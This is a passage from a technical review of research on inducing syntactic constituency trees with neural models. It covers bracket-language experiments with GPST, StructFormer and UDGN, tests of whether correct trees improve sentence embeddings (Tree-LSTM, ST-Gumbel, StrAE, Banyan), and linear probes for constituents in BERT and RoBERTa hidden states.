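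Finally, Kemal and Lieck trained one new model per group on the combined trees, with a larger vector and a much lighter information penalty. The seven final models produced valid trees for 93% of the test sentences on average, and the worst of them for 84%. They also reproduced 93% of the sentences exactly. The results are more impressive on long sentences. In the three groups measured by length, 76%, 92% and 96% of the models' trees for eight-word sentences were valid, compared with 8% of right-branching trees.

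The final models matched the tree that generated the sentence only 49% of the time. Much of the shortfall is unavoidable. In the first data set, the 174 test sentences contain 137 different strings, because an ambiguous string appears once for each tree that generated it. A parser that gives one tree per string can therefore match at most 137 of the 174, or 79%.

A model can group words into constituents correctly even if its word vectors do not cluster by category. In the best single copy, 16 of the 19 words had vectors whose nearest neighbour belonged to a word of the same category. In a final model that parsed almost as well, only seven did.

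Several of Kemal and Lieck's caveats concern how unsupervised the method is. When they chose how many copies to keep by using a separate, unambiguous grammar instead of looking at the parse-validity scores, the validity of the combined trees fell from 92% to 88% on average and from 87% to 80% in the worst of the four original groups. They regard the choice of how many copies to keep as the only remaining dependence on known trees. But they also ended the first stage of training early because parse-validity often peaked and then declined, and detecting that decline required the grammar.

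The final models also use a different tree readout from the single copies, whose trees come from the chart. For a final model, the program tries every binary tree and keeps the one with the lowest training loss, which is feasible only for short sentences. Some of the improvement could come from this change in readout. Voting never produced better trees than the best copy in the group, but it comes close to that copy without anyone having to know which one it is.

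### Three language models on bracket languages

Kemal and Lieck designed their model to find structure in short sentences. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared three existing language models that build some kind of tree while learning to predict words:

- StructFormer predicts syntactic distances and uses them to estimate which word depends on which. These estimates limit what each word can attend to.
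- UDGN, the Unsupervised Dependency Graph Network, estimates the same kind of links with an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions.
- GPST, the Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer, builds a binary constituency tree with a chart similar to DIORA's. A second part then predicts the words from left to right, along with the steps that build the tree.

*Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (2024) reports that trees learned from left-to-right prediction alone lean to one side. GPST therefore separates the two parts, and the part that builds the trees learns from context on both sides.

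StructFormer and UDGN link words instead of grouping them. In *the dog barked*, for example, *the* depends on *dog*, and *dog* depends on *barked*. Arps and colleagues score these models by the share of correct links, which is not comparable with bracketing F1.

The artificial languages consist entirely of brackets. A Dyck-k language has k types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open. The string `([{}]<>)` is valid with four types, but `([{})<>)` is not, because a round bracket closes a square one. Each matching pair and everything inside it form a constituent, so the constituents of the valid string are `{}`, `[{}]`, `<>` and the whole string. Arps and colleagues used 1, 2 and 64 types.

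They also designed Dyck-u, which has two ordinary bracket types and an unspecified type, u, that can pair with any other. It imitates agreement in English. *Fish* can be singular or plural, so *the fish swims* and *the fish swim* are both grammatical, whereas *the child swim* is not. Similarly, `(1 (u )2 )1` is valid and `(1 (u )2 )2` is not. A bracket's type can be uncertain in Dyck-u, but the nesting is always clear because opening and closing brackets look different.

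Arps and colleagues trained each model three times on about 100 million tokens of each language. The ranges below cover the three runs, on new strings no longer than those in training:

| Language | StructFormer, correct links | UDGN, correct links | GPST, precision | GPST, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3–6% | 8% | 25–27% | 46–50% |
| Dyck-2 | 7–17% | 62–67% | 36–43% | 66–80% |
| Dyck-64 | 8% | 72–84% | 47–48% | 88–89% |
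| Dyck-u | 4–8% | 48–78% | 32–37% | 59–68% |

GPST has much higher recall than precision because it produces only binary trees and the true trees are flatter. A binary tree for `([{}]<>)` has seven spans of two or more brackets, but the string has only four constituents, so even a tree that contains all four has a precision of only 57%. In all four languages, GPST's precision is about 0.54 times its recall, which implies that a binary tree containing every true constituent would have a precision of about 54% and an F1 of about 70. GPST's F1 of 62 on Dyck-64 is therefore close to the maximum. *Minimal Pairs and Formal Language Models* (Arps, Kallmeyer and Sajjad, 2026) reports that GPST identifies 67% of true constituents.

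The trees are best with 64 types of bracket and worst with one. Arps and colleagues suggest that very small vocabularies make structure harder to learn. Another likely reason is that structure helps less with prediction when there is only one type. All closing brackets are then the same token, so a model only needs to count the open brackets. With 64 types, it has to find the matching opening bracket to predict the right closing one.

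The three runs of GPST agreed well with each other on the bracket languages. StructFormer's runs mostly disagreed, because its estimates were spread so evenly over possible links that the most likely link meant little. Its runs did agree on Dyck-64, but without recovering the structure. They linked between 78% and 91% of the brackets to the marker at the start of the string, and nearly all the rest to the marker at the end. UDGN failed similarly on Dyck-1, where every run linked half the brackets to each marker. Choosing models by peer agreement would fail in such cases.

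The models were also tested on minimal pairs, each made up of a valid string and a corrupted version of it. One kind of corruption swaps two matching brackets, turning `([{}]<>)` into `([}{]<>)`. All the models identified the valid string almost every time when the strings were the length they had trained on. StructFormer did so even though nearly all its trees were wrong, so it did not need correct trees to pass these tests.

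The models' accuracy differed on strings up to twice as long as those in training. On Dyck-u, GPST had the highest accuracy throughout and lost the least accuracy when the corrupted brackets were far apart. UDGN also beat an ordinary transformer, by 8.8 points when matching brackets were swapped, while StructFormer was only slightly better than the transformer. GPST and UDGN, the two models that recovered much of the bracket structure, were also more accurate on the longer strings. This does not establish that the trees were the reason, because only three architectures were compared and they differ in many other ways.

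### The same models on English

Arps and colleagues also trained the models on about 85 million words of English, using the output of supervised parsers as reference trees. GPST's third run had a recall of 55%, a precision of 33% and an F1 of 41. As with the bracket languages, the reference trees are flatter than GPST's binary trees, which lowers precision. StructFormer's links matched the parser's in only 14% to 26% of cases.

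Agreement between runs was imperfect for all three models. GPST's runs differed even in how left-branching their trees were. The F1 between its trees and left-branching trees was 16 in the first run, 30 in the second and 40 in the third. The third run's trees were about as similar to left-branching trees, which don't depend on the words, as to the parser's trees. The trees also kept changing late in training, when perplexity was barely improving.

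An ordinary transformer was the best at prediction and at BLiMP, the English minimal-pair benchmark. Its pseudo-perplexity was better than StructFormer's and UDGN's. GPST predicts from left to right and has an ordinary perplexity, which is not comparable with the others. These are some of the BLiMP results for the best run of each model:

| | Transformer | StructFormer | UDGN | GPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
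| Overall | 76.3% | 73.5% | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 85.6% | 84.2% | 73.8% | 87.6% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 67.0% | 66.3% | 59.4% | 73.7% |
| Ellipsis | 80.7% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 59.2% |
| Noun with *this*, *these* and similar words | 93.8% | 91.2% | 87.0% | 83.0% |

GPST does best where a verb must agree with a distant noun, the English pattern closest to matching brackets. It scores below the transformer in seven of the twelve categories, most clearly in ellipsis. StructFormer scores higher overall than GPST, although its links rarely match the parser's. Ranking models by BLiMP would therefore be a poor way to tell which one induces sensible structure.

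Minimal-pair scores also vary much less between runs than trees do. On the bracket languages, runs of the same model differed by at most 3 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 kinds of minimal pair under 96 training configurations. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the best and worst seeds differed by 0.061 on average. Runs with nearly the same minimal-pair scores can therefore still group the words differently.

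### From small languages to natural language

Success on an artificial language shows that a training method can find constituents under favourable conditions. Bracket languages are unusually favourable because every token marks the start or end of a constituent and no string has two structures. English has few such markers and much ambiguity. Kemal and Lieck's language is also ambiguous, but it has only 19 words, so the model sees each word in many combinations.

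In *On the relative impact of categorical and semantic information*, Venant and Suzuki (2025) tested which properties of a language lead models to the intended trees. They generated artificial French with 951 nouns and 54 verbs, in which relative clauses can modify nouns. They independently varied whether verbs tend to occur with nouns that make sense with them (a journalist is more likely than an article to write something) and whether the language allows nesting in the middle of a phrase, as in *the article that the journalist wrote won a prize*.

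If a language has no nesting in the middle of its sentences, a grammar that produces only right-branching trees can fit the data perfectly. For example, *the student who questions the professor caused a problem* ends in *the professor caused a problem*, which could be a sentence itself. A grammar can treat that string as a sentence and still generate all the right sentences with the right probabilities, although no linguist would call it a constituent here. A model could therefore predict perfectly and still assign the wrong trees, even with unlimited data. Nesting in the middle rules this out because each noun must be matched with its later verb, as an opening bracket is matched with a closing one.

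Venant and Suzuki found that nesting one phrase in the middle of another led models towards the intended trees more strongly than sensible word combinations alone, and that the two together worked best. The effect differed greatly between architectures. Bracket languages are full of this nesting, but people seldom use several levels of it, so results on brackets may overstate how easily the same model would find phrases in English.

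The training task also matters. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained transformers on five artificial data sets and tested whether they generalised by hierarchical structure. Models trained to predict text did so consistently, but models trained to classify sentences or to turn one sequence into another often did not. A positive result therefore applies to a particular combination of language, model and task.

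Another way to connect the two kinds of language is to train a model on brackets and then on natural text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reported that this gives models useful linguistic biases. One of its languages was k-Shuffle Dyck, in which brackets may cross, as in `([{])}`. Crossing pairs do not form nested constituents, so a benefit from that language would not show that the model had learned to build trees. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) later tried the method on six European languages and concluded that it doesn't always help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) added tasks without grammar, such as deleting repeated tokens from a list. It found a lasting benefit but did not attribute it to grammar.

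Kemal and Lieck make no claim about natural text, which they plan to try next. Real sentences are too long for their method of testing every binary tree, so they will need an approximate chart. They will also no longer have a complete list of valid trees, so they will not be able to tell a different but valid analysis from a mistake.

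## Whether the correct tree makes a better sentence embedding

Researchers can also judge a tree by whether it improves the sentence embedding (the vector that represents the sentence). An encoder that combines words along correct constituents might produce a better embedding than one that combines them in another order. If so, training an encoder to produce good embeddings would push it towards finding constituents. To test whether the correct tree helps, researchers keep the encoder fixed, change only the tree, and compare the embeddings on the same tasks.

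An early study, *Cutting Recursive Autoencoder Trees* (Scheible and Schütze, 2013), removed the tree from a 2011 model instead of replacing it. The model builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two adjacent vectors it can best reconstruct, while learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A classifier then uses the average of all the vectors in the tree. The classifier was right on 76.8% of test sentences with full trees and 77.3% with the word vectors alone, a gap of about six sentences, so the trees probably made no difference.

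The upper parts of the trees did contain useful information. When Scheible and Schütze replaced the trained word vectors with random ones for this last step, accuracy fell to 58.1% with words alone but stayed at 77.5% with full trees. The trees mostly duplicated what the trained word vectors already provided. They also made little grammatical sense. Two people checked how 20 trees handled negation or words like *and*, and no tree was acceptable to both.

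### Changing only the tree

Many later experiments use a Tree-LSTM, which gives each node of the tree a hidden vector h and a memory vector c. It computes these from the node's left child l and right child r:

- c = f_l ⊙ c_l + f_r ⊙ c_r + i ⊙ g
- h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and g is new content. The gates f_l, f_r, i and o contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much passes through. The network computes g and the gates from h_l and h_r, using the same learned weights at every node, so it can use any binary tree without adding parameters. With a left-branching tree, it is nearly the same as an ordinary left-to-right LSTM.

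Random, balanced, left-branching and right-branching trees again serve as controls, but they differ in how many merges separate each word from the sentence vector, which could affect the embedding. In an eight-word sentence, a balanced tree puts every word three merges away, while a right-branching tree puts the first word one merge away and the last two words seven merges away.

### Learning trees from an inference task

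Williams and colleagues compared supplied trees with trees that two models, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, learned. All the models trained on the entailment task described earlier. The classifier receives the two sentence vectors, their difference and their entry-by-entry product. Its errors are the only training signal for the learned trees.

RL-SPINN builds a tree with two actions. SHIFT places the next word on a stack, and REDUCE replaces the top two items with their combination. For *the cat sat down*, the sequence SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, REDUCE produces ((the cat) (sat down)). A small classifier picks each action. Ordinary gradient training can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices, so RL-SPINN uses reinforcement learning. It samples a sequence of actions, then makes those actions more likely if the result was better than the recent average and less likely if it was worse.

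Choi, Yoo and Lee (2018) introduced ST-Gumbel in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*. At each step, a Tree-LSTM computes a candidate vector for every pair of neighbours. The model scores each candidate by its dot product with a learned vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For three pairs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

During training, the model adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and merges the pair with the highest result, so it selects each pair with exactly the probability assigned to it. When the model computes gradients, it treats this choice as a smooth softmax, so an error can adjust the scores of all the pairs. After training, the model leaves out the noise.

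Choi and colleagues reported 85.6% accuracy on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, compared with 83.2% for a model trained on parser trees. They suggested that the syntactic tree may not be the best structure for every task. But the two models also differ in other ways, so Williams and colleagues rebuilt both kinds of model in shared code and added the missing controls.

### Similar accuracy from very different trees

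The table shows their results on MultiNLI. In the main version, a small network first processes the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector contains some context before tree-building starts. The second accuracy column gives results without this network. The last three columns describe the trees from the main version, and depth is the average number of steps from the sentence vector to a word.

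| Source of trees | Accuracy | Accuracy without context | F1 with treebank | Self-F1 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Parser | 68.2% | 67.6% | – | – | 5.7 |
| Random | 68.0% | 66.2% | 21.3 | 32.6 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | 68.2% | 66.5% | 21.3 | 100.0 | 3.9 |
| Model trained to parse (SPINN-NC) | 68.1% | 67.8% | 54.3 | 73.2 | 6.1 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3% | 67.4% | 13.2 | 92.7 | 8.6 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5% | 67.5% | 19.0 | 49.9 | 4.1 |
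| No tree (LSTM) | 69.1% | – | – | – | – |

Replacing the parser's trees with random ones lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs of the same model. Each accuracy comes from the best of five runs. Without the context network, accuracy with the parser's trees is 1.4 points higher than with random trees and 1.1 points higher than with balanced trees. The context network may therefore make up for a bad tree, although differences of this size between single runs are weak evidence.

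ST-Gumbel and SPINN-NC combine vectors in the same way and differ only in how they learn to build trees. SPINN-NC learns by imitating a parser, and its trees match the treebank far better than ST-Gumbel's. ST-Gumbel's trees match it slightly less well than random trees do. Despite its worse trees, ST-Gumbel is 1.4 points more accurate on the inference task.

RL-SPINN's trees have an F1 of 95 against strictly left-branching trees. This pattern is easy to learn because the model only has to choose REDUCE whenever it can, regardless of the words. RL-SPINN therefore combines words in nearly the same order as the LSTM, but its accuracy is 1.8 points lower. This gap is nine times the accuracy gap between using the parser's trees and using random trees, so details of the architecture and training can affect accuracy much more than the tree does.

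RL-SPINN's runs agree so closely only because they all settled on this left-branching pattern. ST-Gumbel's self-F1 of 49.9 is harder to dismiss, because it is well above the 32.6 for random trees and the model's trees follow no single pattern.

Williams and colleagues traced part of this agreement to a few patterns that raise self-F1 without forming a grammar. ST-Gumbel grouped the first two words of a sentence in 77% of its trees, compared with about 50% for random trees and 28% for the models trained to parse. This is correct for a sentence that begins *The dog* but not for one that begins *Kings frequently*. The model grouped the last two tokens about as often, which usually joined a word to the full stop. It also tended to attach a negation word to the next word, so *not at all* became ((not at) all).

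Tree depth may contribute to ST-Gumbel's accuracy, but it can't explain these results by itself. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees make learning easier because each word passes through fewer layers on its way to the classifier, and ST-Gumbel's trees are shallower than the parser's. But balanced trees are shallower still and score 1.3 points lower than ST-Gumbel, while the LSTM, which combines words one at a time, scores almost as high as ST-Gumbel.

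### Depth, balance and word position

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, tested the same idea on ten tasks, with five runs for each result. The table shows four of the tasks, for encoders that include a context network. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference text.

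| Task | Parser | Balanced | Left-branching | Right-branching | ST-Gumbel | No tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (SNLI) | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Translation into Chinese | 22.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 72.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 75.3 | 67.0 |

With the context network, the parser's trees did not outscore all the other trees on any of the ten tasks. Without it, they did so on two tasks, by 0.3 points each. On SNLI they led balanced trees by only 0.2 points, which gives little support to the idea that the context network was hiding a large benefit from syntax.

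Right-branching trees do best when the model has to generate a sentence. Shi, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to word position. The decoder writes from left to right, so a mistake in the first few words can spoil the rest, and a right-branching tree keeps those words closest to the sentence vector. To test this, they measured how much a small change in each word's vector changes the sentence vector. Encoders with right-branching trees responded most to the early words. Left-branching trees are equally deep but score 7.5 points lower at reproducing sentences, so the difference can't come from depth.

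To study depth, the researchers generated random trees with an adjustable shape. At each step, the program splits a group of words in half with probability ρ and otherwise splits off the last word. With ρ = 0 the tree is left-branching, and with ρ = 1 it is balanced. On three tasks, scores generally rose as ρ increased and the trees became shallower. This supports the suggestion of Williams and colleagues, but raising ρ also makes the trees more balanced and reduces the advantage of the last words, so the experiment doesn't show which change matters most. It shows that trees can improve an embedding even when they contain no syntax.

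An improvement that comes from changing the encoder can also look like a benefit from better trees. In *Unsupervised Learning of Explainable Parse Trees for Improved Generalisation*, Sahay, Maheshwari and colleagues (2021) added attention to ST-Gumbel, so that the classifier receives a weighted average of all the nodes in the tree. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 84.4% to 85.9%, and they report that the trees also became more like the Stanford Parser's.

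The higher accuracy that Sahay and colleagues found may have come from attention rather than from the better trees, because attention gives each word a short path to the classifier whatever the tree is. When Shi, Zhou and colleagues added attention on the noun-relation task, accuracy rose to between 72.1% and 72.5% with every fixed tree they tried, and to 72.5% with no tree.

### An autoencoder confined to its tree

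In most of these encoders, information can bypass a bad tree through a context network or a memory vector. The tasks also come with labels, which a classifier may predict from a few words. *StrAE* (Opper, Prokhorov and Siddharth, 2023) avoids both problems with an autoencoder that trains without labels and passes information only along the branches of a supplied tree.

Like Kemal and Lieck's token-merging autoencoder, StrAE compresses the whole sentence into one vector and then undoes the merges along the same tree. It arranges each vector of 100 numbers as a 10 × 10 grid. It merges two neighbours by placing their grids side by side and multiplying the result by a learned 20 × 10 matrix. It undoes a merge by multiplying the parent's grid by a learned 10 × 20 matrix and cutting the result in half. Both steps also add a learned constant. Apart from the word vectors, the model has only 430 parameters.

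Each span gets two vectors. The upward vector depends only on the words inside the span, so *ate doughnuts* has the same upward vector in every sentence where the tree groups those words. The downward vector comes from the sentence vector, so it also reflects who ate the doughnuts.

The simpler training objective is cross-entropy. The model predicts each word from its downward vector, and the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct words. This places no direct requirement on the vectors of longer spans. The contrastive objective applies to every node: a span's upward vector should resemble its own downward vector more than that of any other node in the batch. For M nodes, with A_ij as the cosine similarity between upward vector i and downward vector j,

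loss = −(1/2M) · Σ [ ln P(i | row i) + ln P(i | column i) ]

Each P comes from a softmax over one row or column of A, whose similarities are first divided by a temperature, here 0.2. Suppose an upward vector has a similarity of 0.8 with its own downward vector and 0.4 and 0.2 with two others. The softmax gives the correct match a probability of 84%, which adds 0.17 to the sum of negative log-probabilities. Raising the first similarity or lowering the others reduces the loss.

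Opper and colleagues trained StrAE on about 10 million tokens of Wikipedia with three kinds of tree. Without any further training, they compared the cosine similarity between pairs of words or sentences with human ratings of how close their meanings are. They did the same with a Tree-LSTM and with the IORNN, the kind of network used in DIORA. The table covers every combination of network, objective and tree. The scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100, averaged over three tests for words and four for sentences.

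| Network and objective | Words: parser | Words: right-branching | Words: balanced | Sentences: parser | Sentences: right-branching | Sentences: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrAE, contrastive | 38.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 44.3 | 11.8 | 16.4 |
| StrAE, cross-entropy | 35.0 | 6.8 | 33.7 | 19.4 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| IORNN, contrastive | 13.5 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| IORNN, cross-entropy | 39.5 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
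| Tree-LSTM, contrastive | 21.5 | 24.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| Tree-LSTM, cross-entropy | 32.1 | 19.9 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

For StrAE with the contrastive objective, the parser's trees raise the sentence score by 28 points over balanced trees and by 32 over right-branching ones. With cross-entropy, these leads shrink to about 8 and 6 points. In the other two networks, the parser's trees have no consistent advantage, and the Tree-LSTM's sentence vectors are better with right-branching trees under both objectives. How much syntax appears to matter for sentence similarity therefore depends on which network and objective a researcher tests.

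Opper and colleagues attribute the difference to how strictly each network follows the tree. When the IORNN computes a word's downward vector, it also uses the upward vector of the word's sibling, so it can make predictions from a neighbour without relying on the sentence vector. The Tree-LSTM can keep selected information in its memory vectors. StrAE has neither option, so a poor merge order directly damages the embedding.

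How much the trees matter also depends on the test. Opper and colleagues trained small classifiers on the frozen embeddings. Contrastive StrAE detected paraphrases with 67.2% accuracy with the parser's trees and 68.0% with balanced trees. On entailment, the scores were 56.2% and 53.5%. The choice of trees therefore hardly changes the accuracy of these classifiers, although it changes sentence similarity scores by 28 points.

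A consistent merge order might explain StrAE's result. Depth does not, because the balanced trees are the shallowest of the three kinds. Opper and colleagues point out that reconstruction requires a somewhat consistent merge order, which right-branching and balanced trees do not provide. A right-branching tree makes *the old man* a span only at the end of a sentence, and a balanced tree groups it differently depending on its position. A parser usually groups it the same way everywhere, so the model repeats the same merge many times. Trees that were consistent but grammatically wrong might therefore work nearly as well as correct ones.

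### Letting the embeddings choose the tree

Self-StrAE, a variant from the same study, comes close to testing this possibility. It builds its own tree instead of receiving one, by repeatedly merging the two neighbours whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity. The decoder then undoes the merges in reverse order. If *ate* and *doughnuts* are the most similar neighbours in *Homer ate doughnuts*, the result is (Homer (ate doughnuts)). The trees can change during training because the vectors do.

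The trees are neither trivial nor close to standard syntax. For sentences averaging about 24 tokens, the trees have a depth of 9, compared with 5 for balanced trees and 23 for right-branching ones. Some of the trees separate clauses sensibly, but in a phrase like *will be cancelled*, the model groups *will be*, where a parser would group *be cancelled*. Opper and colleagues suspect that the model relies on how often words occur together.

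Even so, Self-StrAE's average sentence score is 40.8 when it starts from whole words and 43.0 when it starts from word pieces, compared with 44.3 for StrAE with the parser's trees. Most of the improvement over balanced trees therefore does not require correct syntax. It does not require an explicit tree either, since a small RoBERTa trained on the same text scores 42.1, although it has almost 4 million parameters besides its word vectors.

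Later versions improved the embeddings but not the procedure that chooses the trees. Opper and Siddharth (2024), in *Self-StrAE at SemEval-2024 Task 1*, combined the two objectives, applying cross-entropy to words and the contrastive loss to longer spans. The combination scored 48.4 on one sentence-similarity test, against 40.1 for the contrastive loss alone and 22.4 for cross-entropy alone. They also divided each vector into 128 parts of two numbers each, which reduced the model to 22 parameters besides the word vectors. The best run then scored 60.9 on the same test, but the average over four runs was 46.6 because about one run in four failed to learn anything useful. Because runs vary this much, a comparison of two kinds of tree would need many runs of each.

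The successor model, Banyan, is more stable. Opper and Siddharth (2024), in *Banyan*, made two changes to the network. If the same span occurs in several sentences of a batch, Banyan represents it with a single node and averages its downward vectors over all those contexts. This directly rewards consistent grouping. Banyan also replaces the merge matrix with a simple weighted sum:

parent = a · left + b · right + constant

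The weights a and b are learned numbers between 0 and 1. If both are 0.8, a word three merges below the sentence vector has a weight of 0.51 in it, and a word ten merges below has a weight of 0.11.

A Banyan sentence vector is therefore a weighted sum of the sentence's word vectors, plus a constant that depends only on the shape of the tree. After training, the tree affects the embedding only through the weights and this constant. A tree could thus improve an embedding just by placing uninformative words deep in the tree. Weighting alone can have a large effect. In the same evaluation, removing common words such as *the* raised the score of averaged GloVe word vectors from 33.8 to 45.0.

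Averaged over eight sentence-similarity tests, Self-StrAE scores 46.6 and Banyan 63.0. These are the results with and without each change:

| Model | Separate trees | Shared nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original merge function, contrastive loss | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| Weighted sum, contrastive loss | 49.7 | 55.2 |
| Weighted sum, cross-entropy | 59.9 | 63.0 |

In Banyan, the merge function and the objective together add 12 to 13 points, and sharing nodes adds 3 to 6. Cross-entropy works better than the contrastive loss, the opposite of the StrAE result. Banyan still chooses which neighbours to merge greedily by cosine similarity, so its higher score is not evidence that it finds better constituents. The score also does not show whether parser trees would still help, because the importance of the tree in StrAE depended on the parts that Banyan replaced.

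### When a gain is evidence about structure

Comparing a tree-based encoder with a plain average of word vectors tests more than the effect of the tree. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, trained an encoder that combines RoBERTa's word vectors along a parser's trees. Seven probes for properties such as tense reached an average accuracy of 81.9% on its embeddings and 75.9% on averaged RoBERTa vectors. The tree may not explain all of this gain, because the encoder also adds a trained network.

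Two of the seven probes test properties of the tree itself (its depth and the types of constituent directly below the root). The encoder receives that tree as input and learns to predict constituent types during training, so success on these probes mainly shows that the embedding preserves what the parser supplied. The encoder's lead in identifying whether the subject is singular or plural (91.6% compared with 86.5%) is more informative, because the tree does not directly contain the answer. Even so, measuring how much the correct tree contributed to that lead would require testing the same encoder with wrong trees.

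*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) includes this control for language models that generate a sentence together with the brackets of its tree. The brackets make the sequence longer, which gives the model more computation per word, and this alone might improve its predictions. Left- and right-branching trees also add brackets, but they led to worse perplexity and much worse scores on syntactic tests than real parses did. The extra computation therefore can't explain the benefit of real parses. But left- and right-branching trees also differ from real parses in depth and consistency, as they do in the StrAE experiment.

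A stricter control would keep the shape of real parses and break only their connection to the words, for example by giving each sentence the parse of another sentence of the same length. Depth and balance would then be the same on average, so they could not explain a difference. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) reports a related test with a large language model that can attend to a parse of its input. Trees from a weaker parser lowered the model's scores on both syntactic tests and general benchmarks, random trees lowered them further, and permuted versions of the good parses lowered them most. In that model, the benefit depends on the quality of the trees. But the scores measure the performance of a language model already trained on a great deal of English, so they do not show whether correct trees would improve the embeddings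 of an encoder like StrAE more than consistent but incorrect ones.

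## Finding constituents in the hidden states of pretrained models

Most current language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, do not combine words along a tree, so they have no merge order to compare with a treebank. But they compute a hidden state (a vector) for every token at every layer, and these vectors may contain information about constituents. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small supervised model. Because a probe is trained on annotated trees, it can detect structure that the other readouts miss, but its success is also harder to interpret.

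A successful probe shows that a predictor can recover structure from the hidden states. Before concluding that the model represents the structure, we have to rule out that the probe learned the task on its own or relied on related properties such as word meaning and position. Even if the model does represent the structure, it uses it only if changing the structure in the hidden states would change the model's output.

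### How a probe works

A probing experiment has four steps:

1. Freeze the language model, so that training the probe cannot change it.
2. Run the model on sentences from a treebank and save its hidden states, usually from one layer. If the tokenizer splits a word, average the vectors of the pieces.
3. Train the probe to predict some property of each sentence's tree from these vectors.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

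The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, predicts distances in a dependency tree, which consists of word-to-word links like those that StructFormer and UDGN estimate. In *the old man saw the dog*, the first *the* and *old* depend on *man*, the second *the* depends on *dog*, and *man* and *dog* both depend on *saw*. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so it is 1 between *man* and *saw* and 3 between the first *the* and *dog*. For two words with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, the probe estimates this distance as

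d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

B is a learned matrix, the same for every sentence, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Training adjusts B to reduce the average absolute difference between d and the true distance. If B maps the first *the* to (0, 0, 1), *man* to (0, 0, 0), *saw* to (1, 0, 0) and *dog* to (1, 1, 0), all six squared distances between these words match the tree. To produce a tree for a new sentence, a program joins all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of the true tree's links that the program recovers.

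A dependency tree implies some constituents, because a word and everything below it usually form a phrase. In the example, this gives *the old man* and *the dog*, but not *saw the dog*, because *the old man* also depends on *saw*. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, compared the two kinds of tree on the Penn Treebank. They found that 97% of the groups in the dependency trees also occur in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the groups in the constituency trees occur in the dependency trees. Even a perfect structural probe would therefore miss nearly half of the constituents.

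### A probe for constituents

Arps and colleagues trained probes on constituents directly. The probes are linear, so they can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden states. They had three tasks:

- Shared constituent: predict the type of the smallest constituent that contains two given words. For *old* and *man* it is a noun phrase, and for *man* and *saw* it is the whole sentence.
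- Chunking: predict whether a word begins, continues or ends the shortest phrase it belongs to, or forms a phrase by itself.
- Full tree: for each pair of neighbouring words, predict the type of their smallest shared constituent and how much deeper it lies in the tree than that of the previous pair.

If the whole sentence has depth 1, the smallest constituents shared by the five neighbouring pairs of words in *the old man saw the dog* have depths 2, 2, 1, 2 and 3. Together with the phrase types, these numbers determine the tree. They can also represent flat phrases like *the old man*.

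After training on 38,000 sentences, the full-tree probe reached a labelled F1 of 82.6 with RoBERTa's hidden states and 80.4 with BERT's. Labelled F1 also requires the correct phrase type, so these scores are not comparable with the unlabelled ones in earlier tables. The score was 51.4 with an untrained BERT, which kept its input word vectors but had random weights everywhere else. So a probe can recover much of the constituent structure from the words, their positions and a large treebank, and pretraining adds about 30 points.

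*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) reports a similar result for sentences whose true structure is certain. Its probe recovered trees from small RoBERTa models trained only on sentences from a PCFG, and did much better with the best layer's hidden states than with the input vectors. Perplexity was nearly the same across these models, except for those with a single layer or three attention heads.

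### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough training data may learn a task instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang addressed this with control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Since the labels have no linguistic basis, the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that if selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

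Arps and colleagues used this control together with the untrained BERT. The last column of the table gives results for sentences they turned into nonsense.

| Task | RoBERTa | Random labels | Untrained BERT | RoBERTa, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared constituent | 84.4% | 24.5% | 57.9% | 73.7% |
| Chunking | 95.9% | 79.0% | 68.6% | 90.2% |
| Chunking with phrase types | 90.7% | 76.5% | 52.0% | 81.5% |

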